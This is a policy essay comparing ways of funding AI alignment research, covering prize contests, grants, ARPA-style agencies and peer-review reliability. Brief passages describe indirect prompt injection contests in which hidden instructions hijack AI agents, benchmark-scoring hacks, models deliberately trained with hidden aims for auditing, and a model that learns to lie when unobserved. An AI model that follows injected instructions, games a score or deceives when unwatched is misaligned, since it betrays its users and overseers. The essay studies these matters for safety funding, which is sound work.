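The simplest way to win without achieving anything is to cheat. Hilton and colleagues warned that the program that measures computing use is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts it holds in memory. They made contestants responsible for avoiding such hacks, including when an AI writes the code. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* offered $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, which could include reports of scoring problems, and promised to rescore earlier entries if the measure of computing use changed significantly. These precautions against cheating are sensible, but cheating is the easier part of the problem.

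An honest winning entry could also fail to make AI safer. The contest uses networks with random weights, and a winning algorithm might depend on that randomness. The networks people use are trained, and training creates the structure that makes them capable or dangerous. ARC's underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks as a key open challenge and suggests that a method for them would probably need a record of how training changed the weights. It also leaves open whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks, even random ones.

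ARC plans to master random networks first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Someone would then have to make the methods work on very large models and turn "undermines human control" into something a computer can calculate. If each of those three later steps had a 50 per cent chance of success, a solution to the contest problem would lead to a usable safety method one time in eight. Those odds could easily justify spending $150,000 but would be a weak reason to spend £10 million. ARC is open about the contest being a first step, but a government announcing the winner of an "AI safety prize" might be tempted to claim more.

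A sponsor should avoid the mistake OpenAI's researchers made with the boat-racing game, where they rewarded a score that could be raised without achieving the goal. A larger prize makes this problem more likely because it gives people more reason to look for a gap between the score and the goal. Automated researchers that optimise whatever the sponsor measures also make it more likely.

Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* also scored contestants on something other than safety. They wrote programs to predict the probability that an AI system would answer a question correctly, without running the system. The organisers scored each prediction by squaring the difference between it and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores were better. A prediction of 0.9 scored 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong, while a prediction of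 0.5 always scored 0.25. Better predictions could make safety testing cheaper, but a system that answers correctly may still do things its users don't want.

The Stanford contest, which closed on 30 November 2026, listed a conference presentation and authorship of a joint paper as its rewards. That fits the finding about medals, since academics need publications more than Victorian manufacturers did. But the rules banned teams from sharing code while the contest was open, so nobody could build on a rival's work until it ended. In Polanyi's terms, each team had to work on its own copy of the jigsaw. The organisers had good reason to stop teams copying one another, and they required the top ten to publish their code at the end.

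Paying for interim progress can reduce this problem. ARC Prize (2026), an AI reasoning contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, awarded $37,500 midway through its competition to the best solutions with publicly released code. Other contestants could then use the ideas while there was still time to win the main prize. An alignment prize that runs for several years would need something similar.

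### Paying people to break things

A sponsor can pay people to make an AI system misbehave without first defining safety in full, because each success proves that the system can misbehave. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hid instructions in web pages, forum posts or other material that an AI agent would come across during a task, and tried to make the agent follow them instead of its user.

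Gray Swan's earlier contests are good evidence that prizes attract unexpected people. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who would have struggled to win a research grant in computer security. In the first contest, in September 2024, some models failed within minutes, and most of the better-protected ones failed within about a day.

Models have become harder to break since then, and attacks on agents take more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the ability and the interest. The company has responded with beginners' challenges and training certificates, which suggests that a prize sponsor may eventually have to train its own entrants.

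As with all red-teaming, a model that nobody breaks may still be unsafe, and in a contest the prize may have been too small. A contest like this mainly tests whether outsiders can hijack a system, and much less whether the system has learned bad aims of its own. A government sponsor would need to pay separately for repairs, as DARPA did, and make sure companies couldn't suppress the results. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements. These help companies fix a product before release, but they don't give the public or other researchers independent evidence.

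### Prizes that depend on judgement

When nobody can write a formula or stage a convincing failure, the sponsor can ask experts to choose the winners. ARC did this in early 2022 for a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, but people watching the screen can't tell. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report such information.

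The difficulty is that two kinds of system would do equally well in training, because they give the same answers in every case people can check. One reports what it knows, and the other reports what a person looking at the screen would believe. ARC's researchers judged each proposal by looking for a situation where it would still produce the second kind. A proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if the researchers then found a new one.

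ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 and gave another 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the entrants received something, compared with 7.5 per cent of applicants to the Alignment Project. But the average across all entries was about $1,400, enough to pay for a few days of thinking but not for a serious experiment. None of the proposals solved the problem. Hilton and colleagues later described the prize as "more pedagogical" than their new contest. That seems fair, and $274,000 was not much to spend for nearly 200 proposals on a new problem.

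Expert judges can refuse to reward a clever trick that would satisfy a scoring formula, but entrants have to trust them. An established scientist from another field may be unwilling to spend months on a problem if a few people from a small community will judge the answer by standards that outsiders can't easily see.

The Corrigibility Research Fund relies on judgement even more, because it sets no problem to solve. Corrigibility means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December for excellent research done during the year. The manager looks for good work on research forums and preprint sites, so nobody has to apply or spend weeks writing a proposal. The manager also doesn't need to predict what a good result will look like.

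However, a reward for finished work changes what people do only if they can guess what the judge will like. The fund is managed by one person, who had never made grants before, according to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. The manager invited arguments against the fund's view of corrigibility, which helps, but a researcher with a family to support would still be taking a considerable risk.

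The fund therefore also gives grants in advance, and planned to spend $50,000 to $150,000 on the first round. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* acknowledged that many recipients were newcomers who might not produce much. It is reasonable to give grants to people who need money to start and prizes to people who can already show results. A public funder could do the same on a larger scale, though it would need more than one judge.

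### Britain's £15 million prize

In October 2026 the British government announced a £15 million AI challenge prize in the same package that gave AISI another £120 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) listed the prize separately from the package's four security programmes, alongside an investment fund for British AI companies and an academy for chip design. The article did not specify the prize's subject. Its place in the list suggests an industrial purpose, but that is a guess, and there is no good reason to count the £15 million as alignment funding.

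The Manchester Prize also paid for uses of AI rather than for ways to control it. A US bill described in *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Booker, 2026) comes somewhat closer. It would have the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for specific, measurable goals. Most of the suggested subjects are applications such as health and energy, but one is explainability, which overlaps with interpretability. The foundation would still have to find a measure that distinguishes a true explanation from one that only sounds convincing.

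A government might do this by adapting DARPA's use of planted flaws. A trusted group would train AI models to have a hidden aim, then pay teams that discovered it. The sponsor would know the right answer, and the teams could use any method they liked. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a small version that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues tried at Anthropic. Three of four teams found the hidden aim, and the team that failed did not have access to the model's weights or its training data.

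For £15 million, a sponsor could give twenty teams £300,000 each in advance and keep £9 million for the winners. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the prize money is paid out, each team could expect another £270,000 on average. The total of £570,000 is more than the average Alignment Project grant, so it should be enough to attract university groups as well as companies. The sponsor should use several kinds of hidden aim and keep some secret until the final, so that teams can't easily build a detector for one familiar type.

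Even then, a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because it may leave clearer traces in the model. DARPA could check its method against 18 real software flaws that its contestants found. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of confirmed hidden aims in ordinary models, so a sponsor would have to treat a winning method as promising and keep paying for research on whether it works outside the contest.

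## Which way of funding produces more good research for the money?

A government could spend £15 million on the contest with planted aims or on more grants like the Alignment Project's. No one appears to have compared these options, or any other two ways of funding alignment research. Economists have made such comparisons in medicine, energy and defence, and their results are most useful for deciding how tightly a funder should define the problem.

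### Why funders are hard to compare

A funder that picks the best scientists will have the most successes to report, even if its money changes nothing. A funder can also look ineffective when its money helps, if the recipients would have done poorly without it. The US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms under a federal scheme called Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, found that start-ups with these grants produced patents at about half the rate of other clean-energy start-ups. But the economist Sabrina Howell had found in 2017 that winning a grant led a firm to patent more and made it more likely to attract investors. Both results can be right, because the scheme may attract firms that patent little and then make them patent more than they otherwise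 would.

Howell used a natural experiment, in which something other than merit sorts similar people into different groups, almost as a lottery would. The council panel described earlier, for example, could afford only the top eight of its thirty proposals. The eighth and ninth were probably about equally good, but only the eighth got money. In a regression discontinuity design, economists collect hundreds of such cases and compare the narrow winners with the narrow losers. Any later difference between the two groups is mostly the effect of the grant.

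The method needs a ranking, a cutoff and records of rejected applicants, which funders rarely release. It is also much harder to apply to an ARPA-style agency, where a director chooses projects by personal judgement. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, doesn't score rejected applicants individually, so nobody can identify those who narrowly missed out.

Even with a fair comparison, economists have to decide what to count. Most count papers and patents because databases list them. But a patent shows only that someone wanted to own an invention, and the inventor of a good alignment method might give it away. Citations are better evidence of a paper's influence, but they take years to accumulate and partly measure how many people work on the subject.

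A few projects also produce most of the benefit. *From investment to outcomes* (Chaytor and Gottlieb, 2026) quotes Britain's National Audit Office as finding that transformative impact usually comes from "a small group of highly successful outliers". Comparisons between small numbers of projects therefore depend heavily on luck. Suppose two funders each support 30 projects, and every project has a 10 per cent chance of a major success. Although the funders are equally good, one of them will finish at least three successes ahead 27 per cent of the time. If one funder's projects instead had a 20 per cent chance, each funder would need to support about 200 projects for a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At the Alignment Project's average grant, those 400 projects would cost £180 million.

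### Long, flexible support in medicine

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

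*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story. Stories about winners leave out the scientists who took the same risk and lost their labs, so the paper studies a funder that encourages such risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change projects when they like. It judges them on their five best papers, and the first review is lenient. A scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of money while looking for another funder. NIH's standard grants pay for planned projects, usually for three to five years, and renewal depends much more on early results.

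The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended mainly on NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists in matters such as field, career age and previous highly cited papers. Then they compared changes over time:

effect = (HHMI scientists after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

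This removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups. The economists dropped scientists who had no reasonable match, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others in the final comparison.

HHMI support increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39 per cent, and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most-cited 1 per cent in their year. Some of that second increase came from publishing more, but each paper was also about 40 per cent more likely to reach the top 1 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier research, but flops rose about as much as total output, which weakens that evidence, although the two figures come from different statistical methods. HHMI scientists' later papers also had about 10 per cent less overlap in subject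 keywords with their earlier work, which is a better sign of exploration.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and the economists had no data on the runners-up. HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new anyway. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. The number of top papers roughly doubled, so HHMI would get fewer of them per dollar if its scientists cost more than twice as much as comparable ones. The study is good evidence that elite scientists do more striking work with generous, flexible support, but it doesn't establish that such support is the cheapest way to get that work.

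The two groups performed similarly for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

Ordinary grants also have a respectable record. In 2019 Azoulay and Graff Zivin, with Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, published a study of what happens when NIH spends more on a research area. NIH's funding cutoff sometimes falls between equally good groups of proposals from different areas, so some areas get extra money by luck. The economists traced that money through the resulting papers to the company patents that drew on them. An extra $10 million led to between two and three additional patents, roughly half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The study compares more NIH money with less, so it doesn't show whether another kind of funder would have done better. But it suggests that much of the benefit of directed research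 may turn up outside the area a government chose.

### Narrow and open topics at the US Air Force

HHMI's support combines freedom to choose the problem with other advantages, including time and money, so a reform at the US Air Force provides a better test of that freedom. In the Air Force's own SBIR competitions, officials traditionally named the product they wanted. In one topic, they asked for an electrically conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, where a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

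*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. The Air Force ran both in the same years, set the overall purpose of both, and chose the winners in the same way at level 3. Officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked proposals were funded. The main difference was at level 2, where officials chose the problem in one competition and firms chose it in the other.

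The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The economists followed them until January 2023 and estimated how much a first award changed a firm's chances of later success.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a narrow-topic award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
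| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Slightly negative, if anything |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | No effect |
| More SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, though the evidence is weak |

The contracts matter most, because the military can't use SBIR technology without one. The last row points to a familiar problem with narrow topics. Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", become good at winning small research awards and have little interest in selling anything.

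Open awards were also cheaper, at about $50,000 for three months, against $150,000 for nine. For $1 million, the Air Force could make 20 open awards, which on these estimates would lead to:

20 × 0.114 ≈ 2.3 more firms with military contracts

Each extra firm cost about $440,000, not counting the second awards that many winners went on to receive, which averaged about $830,000. Spending $1 million on narrow-topic awards would pay for fewer than seven, with no detectable gain.

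The open competitions may have had better results only because they attracted better firms. Their applicants were more likely to come from technology centres such as Silicon Valley, and about 10 per cent already had venture capital, compared with 2 per cent of applicants to the narrow competitions. Those firms might have made good use of any award.

Howell and colleagues found that older firms gained at least as much from open awards as young firms did, in both contracts and original patents. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a narrow competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points.

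The economists' most interesting test compared broader and more specific topics within the narrow competitions. They judged each topic's breadth by using software to measure how much its proposals varied. Winners on the broader topics produced more and better patents than winners on the most specific ones. This makes it harder to attribute the result to the new programme's publicity, speed or fashionable applicants. The venture capital result was less robust in these tests and probably depended more on who applied.

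The estimate for contracts has a wide margin of error, and the economists could link a contract only to a firm, not to the technology in its original proposal. Two of them also had ties to the customer. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government adviser during the research. These problems cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the direction of the result, which held up across many checks.

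A DARPA director doesn't normally ask for a product as specific as a replacement for silver paint, so the study doesn't show that the ARPA model fails. The Department of Energy's SBIR topics invite ideas for a whole subsector, such as geothermal energy, and Howell's earlier study found that those awards worked. Howell and colleagues suggest that the broader topics may be one reason for the better results, along with the larger share of new firms. The evidence therefore favours naming a broad problem over specifying a product, but it is little help in deciding whether a director or a panel should choose among the proposals.

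### The record of ARPA-E

ARPA-E provides the best data on what such directors achieve, because other offices in the US Department of Energy fund energy research in more traditional ways. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2017) compared nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between 2010 and 2015. The odds of producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times higher for an ARPA-E award than for similar awards elsewhere in the department.

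ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, reported this as "five times more likely", a common mistake that confuses odds with probability. If 20 per cent of ordinary awards produce both, the odds are 1 to 4. Odds five times higher are 5 to 4, or 56 per cent, which is less than three times as likely. The advantage is still large, and it is evidence against the fear that an agency focused on technology must give up scientific results. But ARPA-E celebrates patents, and its directors can press teams to file them, so part of the difference may come from extra filing rather than better research.

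In the later study, Goldstein and colleagues examined whether the patents led to successful businesses. They followed 1,287 clean-energy firms founded between 2005 and 2010, including 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The comparison groups included start-ups that another energy office had funded and promising applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but then rejected.

The ARPA-E start-ups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for each firm's age, subject, earlier patents and earlier investment. But they were no more likely to survive, be acquired or go public. They might have raised more venture capital, but the plausible range ran from 30 per cent less than similar firms to five times as much. The study included 25 ARPA-E start-ups, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

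The choice of comparison group also affected the results. ARPA-E's start-ups did much better as businesses than the applicants it rejected. But the rejected firms did worse than clean-energy start-ups in general, so outperforming them is weak evidence that the funding helped. Before the awards, 56 per cent of the start-ups ARPA-E funded already had venture capital, compared with 18 per cent of those it rejected.

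The patent result is thus consistent with good management by ARPA-E's directors, good selection by them, or both. Which it was matters less to a government deciding whether to copy the agency, because it would get the selection and the management together. But Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reported Goldstein and colleagues' view that bringing the inventions to market would take further government programmes and market incentives.

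*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who won energy grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' later research moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest for ARPA-E grants and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation. An ARPA-style agency can therefore steer what scientists work on, but the study doesn't show whether they did better work on the new topic than they would have done on the old one, or what they lost by switching.

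### Where the ARPA model works

DARPA's reputation rests mainly on a list of successes, including the network that became the internet. The list doesn't show how many failures the agency paid for, or what the same researchers would have done with other money. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues more cautiously that the ARPA model suits a particular kind of research, which has a practical mission and involves early-stage technologies in a field where the usual system for developing ideas works badly.

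They described the early stage using an S-curve, which plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, speeds up once researchers understand what works, and flattens as the technology approaches its limits. On the steep part of the curve, companies have good reason to invest on their own. Near the bottom they often don't, and reviewers have few results to judge by, so a well-informed director may be able to help by making an early bet. The third condition is that good ideas go untested for reasons unrelated to their merit. For example, the people who could combine them may work in different fields, or nobody may expect to profit from them.

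Alignment seems to meet all three conditions. The mission is clear, the methods are young, and companies leave important work unfunded. But plotting an S-curve requires a measure of progress. A battery researcher can plot the energy stored per kilogram and see whether a new design is improving faster than the old one. Alignment has no agreed measure of that kind, so a director has less evidence for deciding which team to stop.

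An agency that copies DARPA's structure may also lack a customer for its inventions. DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, whose enormous equipment budget makes it a possible customer for successful prototypes. The hack-resistant software from HACMS, for instance, went into a Boeing helicopter. ARPA-E has no such customer, since the Department of Energy doesn't buy the country's batteries and solar panels. Its start-ups' business results are what one would expect from an agency that can help invent things but can't create demand for them.

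Keeping such an agency independent is also difficult. The Department of Homeland Security created its own version of DARPA, called HSARPA, in the early 2000s, but most of the money went to the department's immediate needs and the agency soon lost much of its autonomy. ARPA-E has kept its methods, but the White House budget office once proposed ending its funding, arguing that the private sector was better placed to do the work. A director can't credibly promise a team three years of support if the agency may not last that long.

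The ARPA model also conflicts with the HHMI study on how funders should respond to early failure. The study drew on a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of its three authors, about how to encourage people to explore. In his model, a funder should promise not to drop a researcher after early failure, even when doing so would make sense at the time, because without that promise researchers play safe from the start. An ARPA director instead reserves the right to end a project as soon as it looks like a poor use of money.

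HHMI lets scientists abandon bad projects themselves, while DARPA gives that decision to the director. HHMI's approach should work better when the scientist knows most about whether the research is going well and is honest about it. DARPA's should work better when several teams' work has to fit together, or when a scientist is too attached to a failing idea. None of these studies compares the two directly. One compromise would be to let directors stop projects but keep paying the researchers for another year, so that they could take risks without immediately losing their pay if a project is stopped. HHMI already keeps paying scientists for two years after it ends their appointments.

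### What carries over to alignment

The Air Force study offers the most useful lesson, although only part of its explanation applies to alignment. Howell and colleagues think open topics worked partly because firms knew of technologies that officials had never heard of, and this should be true in alignment too. Nobody at the AI Security Institute could have been expected to write a call for an optimiser that follows a known probability distribution, the idea that Silverstein and Ganguli's team is now testing. The institute named alignment as the problem and accepted proposals outside its own list, which is close to how the Air Force ran its open competitions. AI Forge is narrower because each proposal has to address one of DARPA's listed challenges, but those challenges are still far broader than the silver paint topic.

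The Air Force's open call also worked because the Air Force was a potential customer. A firm with a $50,000 award could show investors that the world's largest military might buy from it, and the hope of a large contract gave the firm a reason to spend its own money. A university group with a method for detecting hidden aims in AI systems has no similar customer in view. If the method works, AI companies may use it for free or ignore it. An open call for alignment research should still bring in better ideas, but it is unlikely to attract as much private money as the Air Force's did.

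A government could create some demand itself. For example, the AI Security Institute could promise to try the best new testing methods on the models it evaluates, or a regulator could require developers to use a method once outside researchers have confirmed that it works. Otherwise, funding alignment research that companies don't already want could lead to many more papers but little change in what companies do, as happened with ARPA-E.

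HHMI's results are harder to apply to alignment because HHMI chose scientists with years of independent achievement, and alignment is too young to have many people with such a record. A funder could choose people who have done excellent work in other fields, but it would be guessing that their talent transfers. The four- or five-year wait is also a problem, because if AI keeps improving at its present speed, a fund that starts to produce results in 2031 may be too late for the systems people most worry about. But freedom to change projects should be more valuable in alignment than in medicine because AI models change so quickly, and a funder can allow it even in a one-year grant.

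The worst gap in the evidence is that there is no good measure of success. An economist comparing two alignment funders today would probably have to count papers and citations. Those counts favor popular topics, and papers have become easier to produce now that AI can write much of the text. A better measure would be whether a method still works when an independent team tries it on a newer model. This wouldn't prove that the method is safe, but it can be checked within a year or so and is harder to inflate.

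Such a measure would also make experiments more practical, because it doesn't depend on rare breakthroughs. Suppose 30 per cent of methods from ordinary grants pass the test, and a funder hopes that letting teams change direction without permission would raise this to 60 per cent. A trial would need about 42 projects in each group to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its only round, so two rounds of that size would be enough.

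The UK Metascience Unit could run the trial. Its report *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) starts from the idea of applying the scientific method to science funding. The unit has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI, and its work includes large randomised trials of UKRI's own funding processes. Its main subject until 2028 is how AI is changing science. But the Alignment Project belongs to the AI Security Institute, so the institute would have to agree to assign some of its grant terms at random.

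## Who can tell a promising alignment project from a poor one?

Whoever picks projects needs research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches will prove worthwhile. A funder can test people's taste by recording their judgements and later comparing them with what happens, even though scientists often treat taste as a gift that nobody can measure. Suppose a reviewer picks her favourite 20 of 40 alignment proposals, and the funder supports all 40. Two years later, independent teams try each method on a newer AI model. If 12 of her favourites work and 6 of the others do, she probably has some taste, although luck alone would give her a lead at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

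Funders almost never run this test, because it means paying for projects that the reviewer advised against. Economists who study taste therefore have to work with the projects that received funding, and they usually measure success by counting citations. They also have to separate taste from deference, since a reviewer could predict success quite well by giving high scores to anyone with a famous laboratory.

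### What NIH panels could see

NIH panels score each proposal, and the agency converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 the best and 100 the worst. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentiles of more than 130,000 funded grants with the papers that followed. They compared proposals that the same panel had judged in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's university and earlier papers and grants. Even then, a percentile about ten points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 1 per cent, so the panels had apparently noticed differences between the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

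Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If you picked one of the more productive grants and one of the less productive ones at random, the more productive one would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

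Both analyses can be right, because Li and Agha looked at averages and Fang and colleagues looked at how well a score predicts a single grant's outcome. In the narrower group, grants that scored ten points better received about 96 more citations on average. But citations varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's full sample. With that much variation, a group of 60 grants that scored ten points better than another group of 60 would collect more citations about four times in five. A signal this weak can be useful to an agency that makes thousands of awards, but an applicant learns almost nothing about a proposal from missing the funding line by two points.

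### Why the best proposals are the hardest to rank

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals, and found no agreement about which proposals were better. A proposal's score depended more on who reviewed it than on the research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning a proposal's weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did this.

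However, NIH had funded all 25 proposals, so the weak ones were missing from the set the reviewers were trying to rank. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee measured the effect of leaving out weak proposals in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They used 72 biomedical proposals with three reviewers each. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.4 across all 72. When they kept only the best proposals, it dropped close to zero, and sometimes to exactly zero.

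Suppose, for example, that proposals have a true merit between 1 and 10, and a panel's score typically misses it by 1.5 points. The panel will put a 9 above a 3 almost every time, but it will put a 9 above an 8.5 only 59 per cent of the time. Its scores are equally accurate in both cases, but the second pair is too close in merit for them to separate reliably. When money is short, most of the decisions that matter are between pairs like that. Erosheva and colleagues added that the reviewers had been scoring proposals across the whole range, and might do better if a funder asked them to compare only the finalists.

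Adding reviewers helps, though slowly. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.3, a fairly typical figure, three reviewers together reach a reliability of 0.56. It takes seven to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3 per cent of the disagreement came from reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, so replacing or retraining them would do little to reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

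The closest evidence to alignment comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of them. That sounds tolerable, but most papers were rejections on which it was easy to agree. About half of the papers that one committee accepted, the other turned down. The results also show what would happen if the conference took fewer papers or more:

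| Share of papers accepted | Share of one committee's choices that the other would leave out | The same share if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (only those picked for talks or special mention) | 89% | 97% |
| 16% (without the borderline acceptances) | 63% | 84% |
| 23% (the actual decisions) | 51% | 77% |
| 34% (with the borderline rejections) | 43% | 66% |

The Alignment Project, which funded 7.5 per cent of its applicants, falls between the first two rows. If grant reviewers are about as consistent as these committees, a second panel would have replaced well over half of the winners.

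In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had chaired, for seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with later citations. Among the rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, those with better scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Grant panels have a harder job than these reviewers because they must judge a plan without seeing results.

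Cortes and Lawrence warned against treating agreement among reviewers as the goal. Two committees that ranked papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. It may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes, so that no single kind of research loses every time.

### Directors who overrule the scores

An ARPA-style director can ignore reviewers' scores. ARPA-E, the US energy agency, collects outside reviews of every full proposal but doesn't bind its directors to them, so its records show how directors' choices differ from the reviewers' rankings. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. They counted a funded project as "promoted" if a panel following the scores would have rejected it. For a director who funded nine projects, that meant any of them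 without one of the nine highest average scores.

By this measure, directors had promoted 55 per cent of the completed projects. If they had ignored the reviews completely, the figure would have been nearer 69 per cent, so the scores did have some influence. Directors tended to prefer a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 to one with three scores of 3, although the averages are the same. They wanted at least one reviewer to be enthusiastic, and a hostile review did little to put them off. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", even when its average score was no higher.

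The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications, and investment or other signs of commercial interest. This is limited evidence of the directors' good judgment, because the promoted projects would also have done as well as the rest if nobody could predict which projects would succeed. The comparison covered only 165 projects, and the result for papers is compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce one. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe the high-scoring proposals that directors had turned down. Kearney worked for an investment firm that backs some of the agency's companies.

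Disagreement among reviewers is not in itself a sign of hidden quality either. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) examined 227 funded biomedical applications and found no association between disagreement and citations. Li and Agha's data provide somewhat better evidence for individual judgement. About 1 per cent of the grants had scores worse than 50 and would not normally have been funded, but NIH staff made exceptions for them. These grants earned more citations than expected from their scores. Staff who have to justify a rare exception may choose more carefully than directors who overrule reviewers half the time.

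ARPA-E's experience shows that directors choose different projects than panels do, with no obvious loss in the first few years, but it doesn't prove that directors judge projects better. Directors can also see a programme as a whole. Several told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mix of technical approaches, which a reviewer who reads only a handful of proposals can't arrange.

### Why alignment is harder to judge

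Alignment researchers disagree about the problem itself, whereas medical reviewers mostly agree on what it would mean to cure a disease, even when they disagree about a proposal. Some alignment researchers start from failures that people can already measure, such as models that lie or flatter their users, and look for training methods that reduce them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from the Anthropic Fellows Program, took this approach. Others, including the theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who devised the stolen-diamond puzzle, worry most about systems whose answers people can no longer check.

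Two reviewers could disagree sharply about a proposal to train a small model to stop lying, with success measured by a standard honesty test. One who follows the first agenda would probably call it excellent, because the problem is real, the test exists, the work is cheap, and a company could use the method next year. One who follows ARC's agenda could call it worthless because, as in the diamond puzzle, a test made up of checkable questions can't distinguish a system that reports what it knows from one that reports what people would believe. The training might even do harm, if the model learned to lie only when nobody would catch it.

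The two reviewers would probably switch roles when judging ARC's work on networks with random weights. The first might see a mathematical curiosity about networks that nobody uses, while the second might see a step towards estimating how often a system will misbehave, even if no one has observed it misbehaving.

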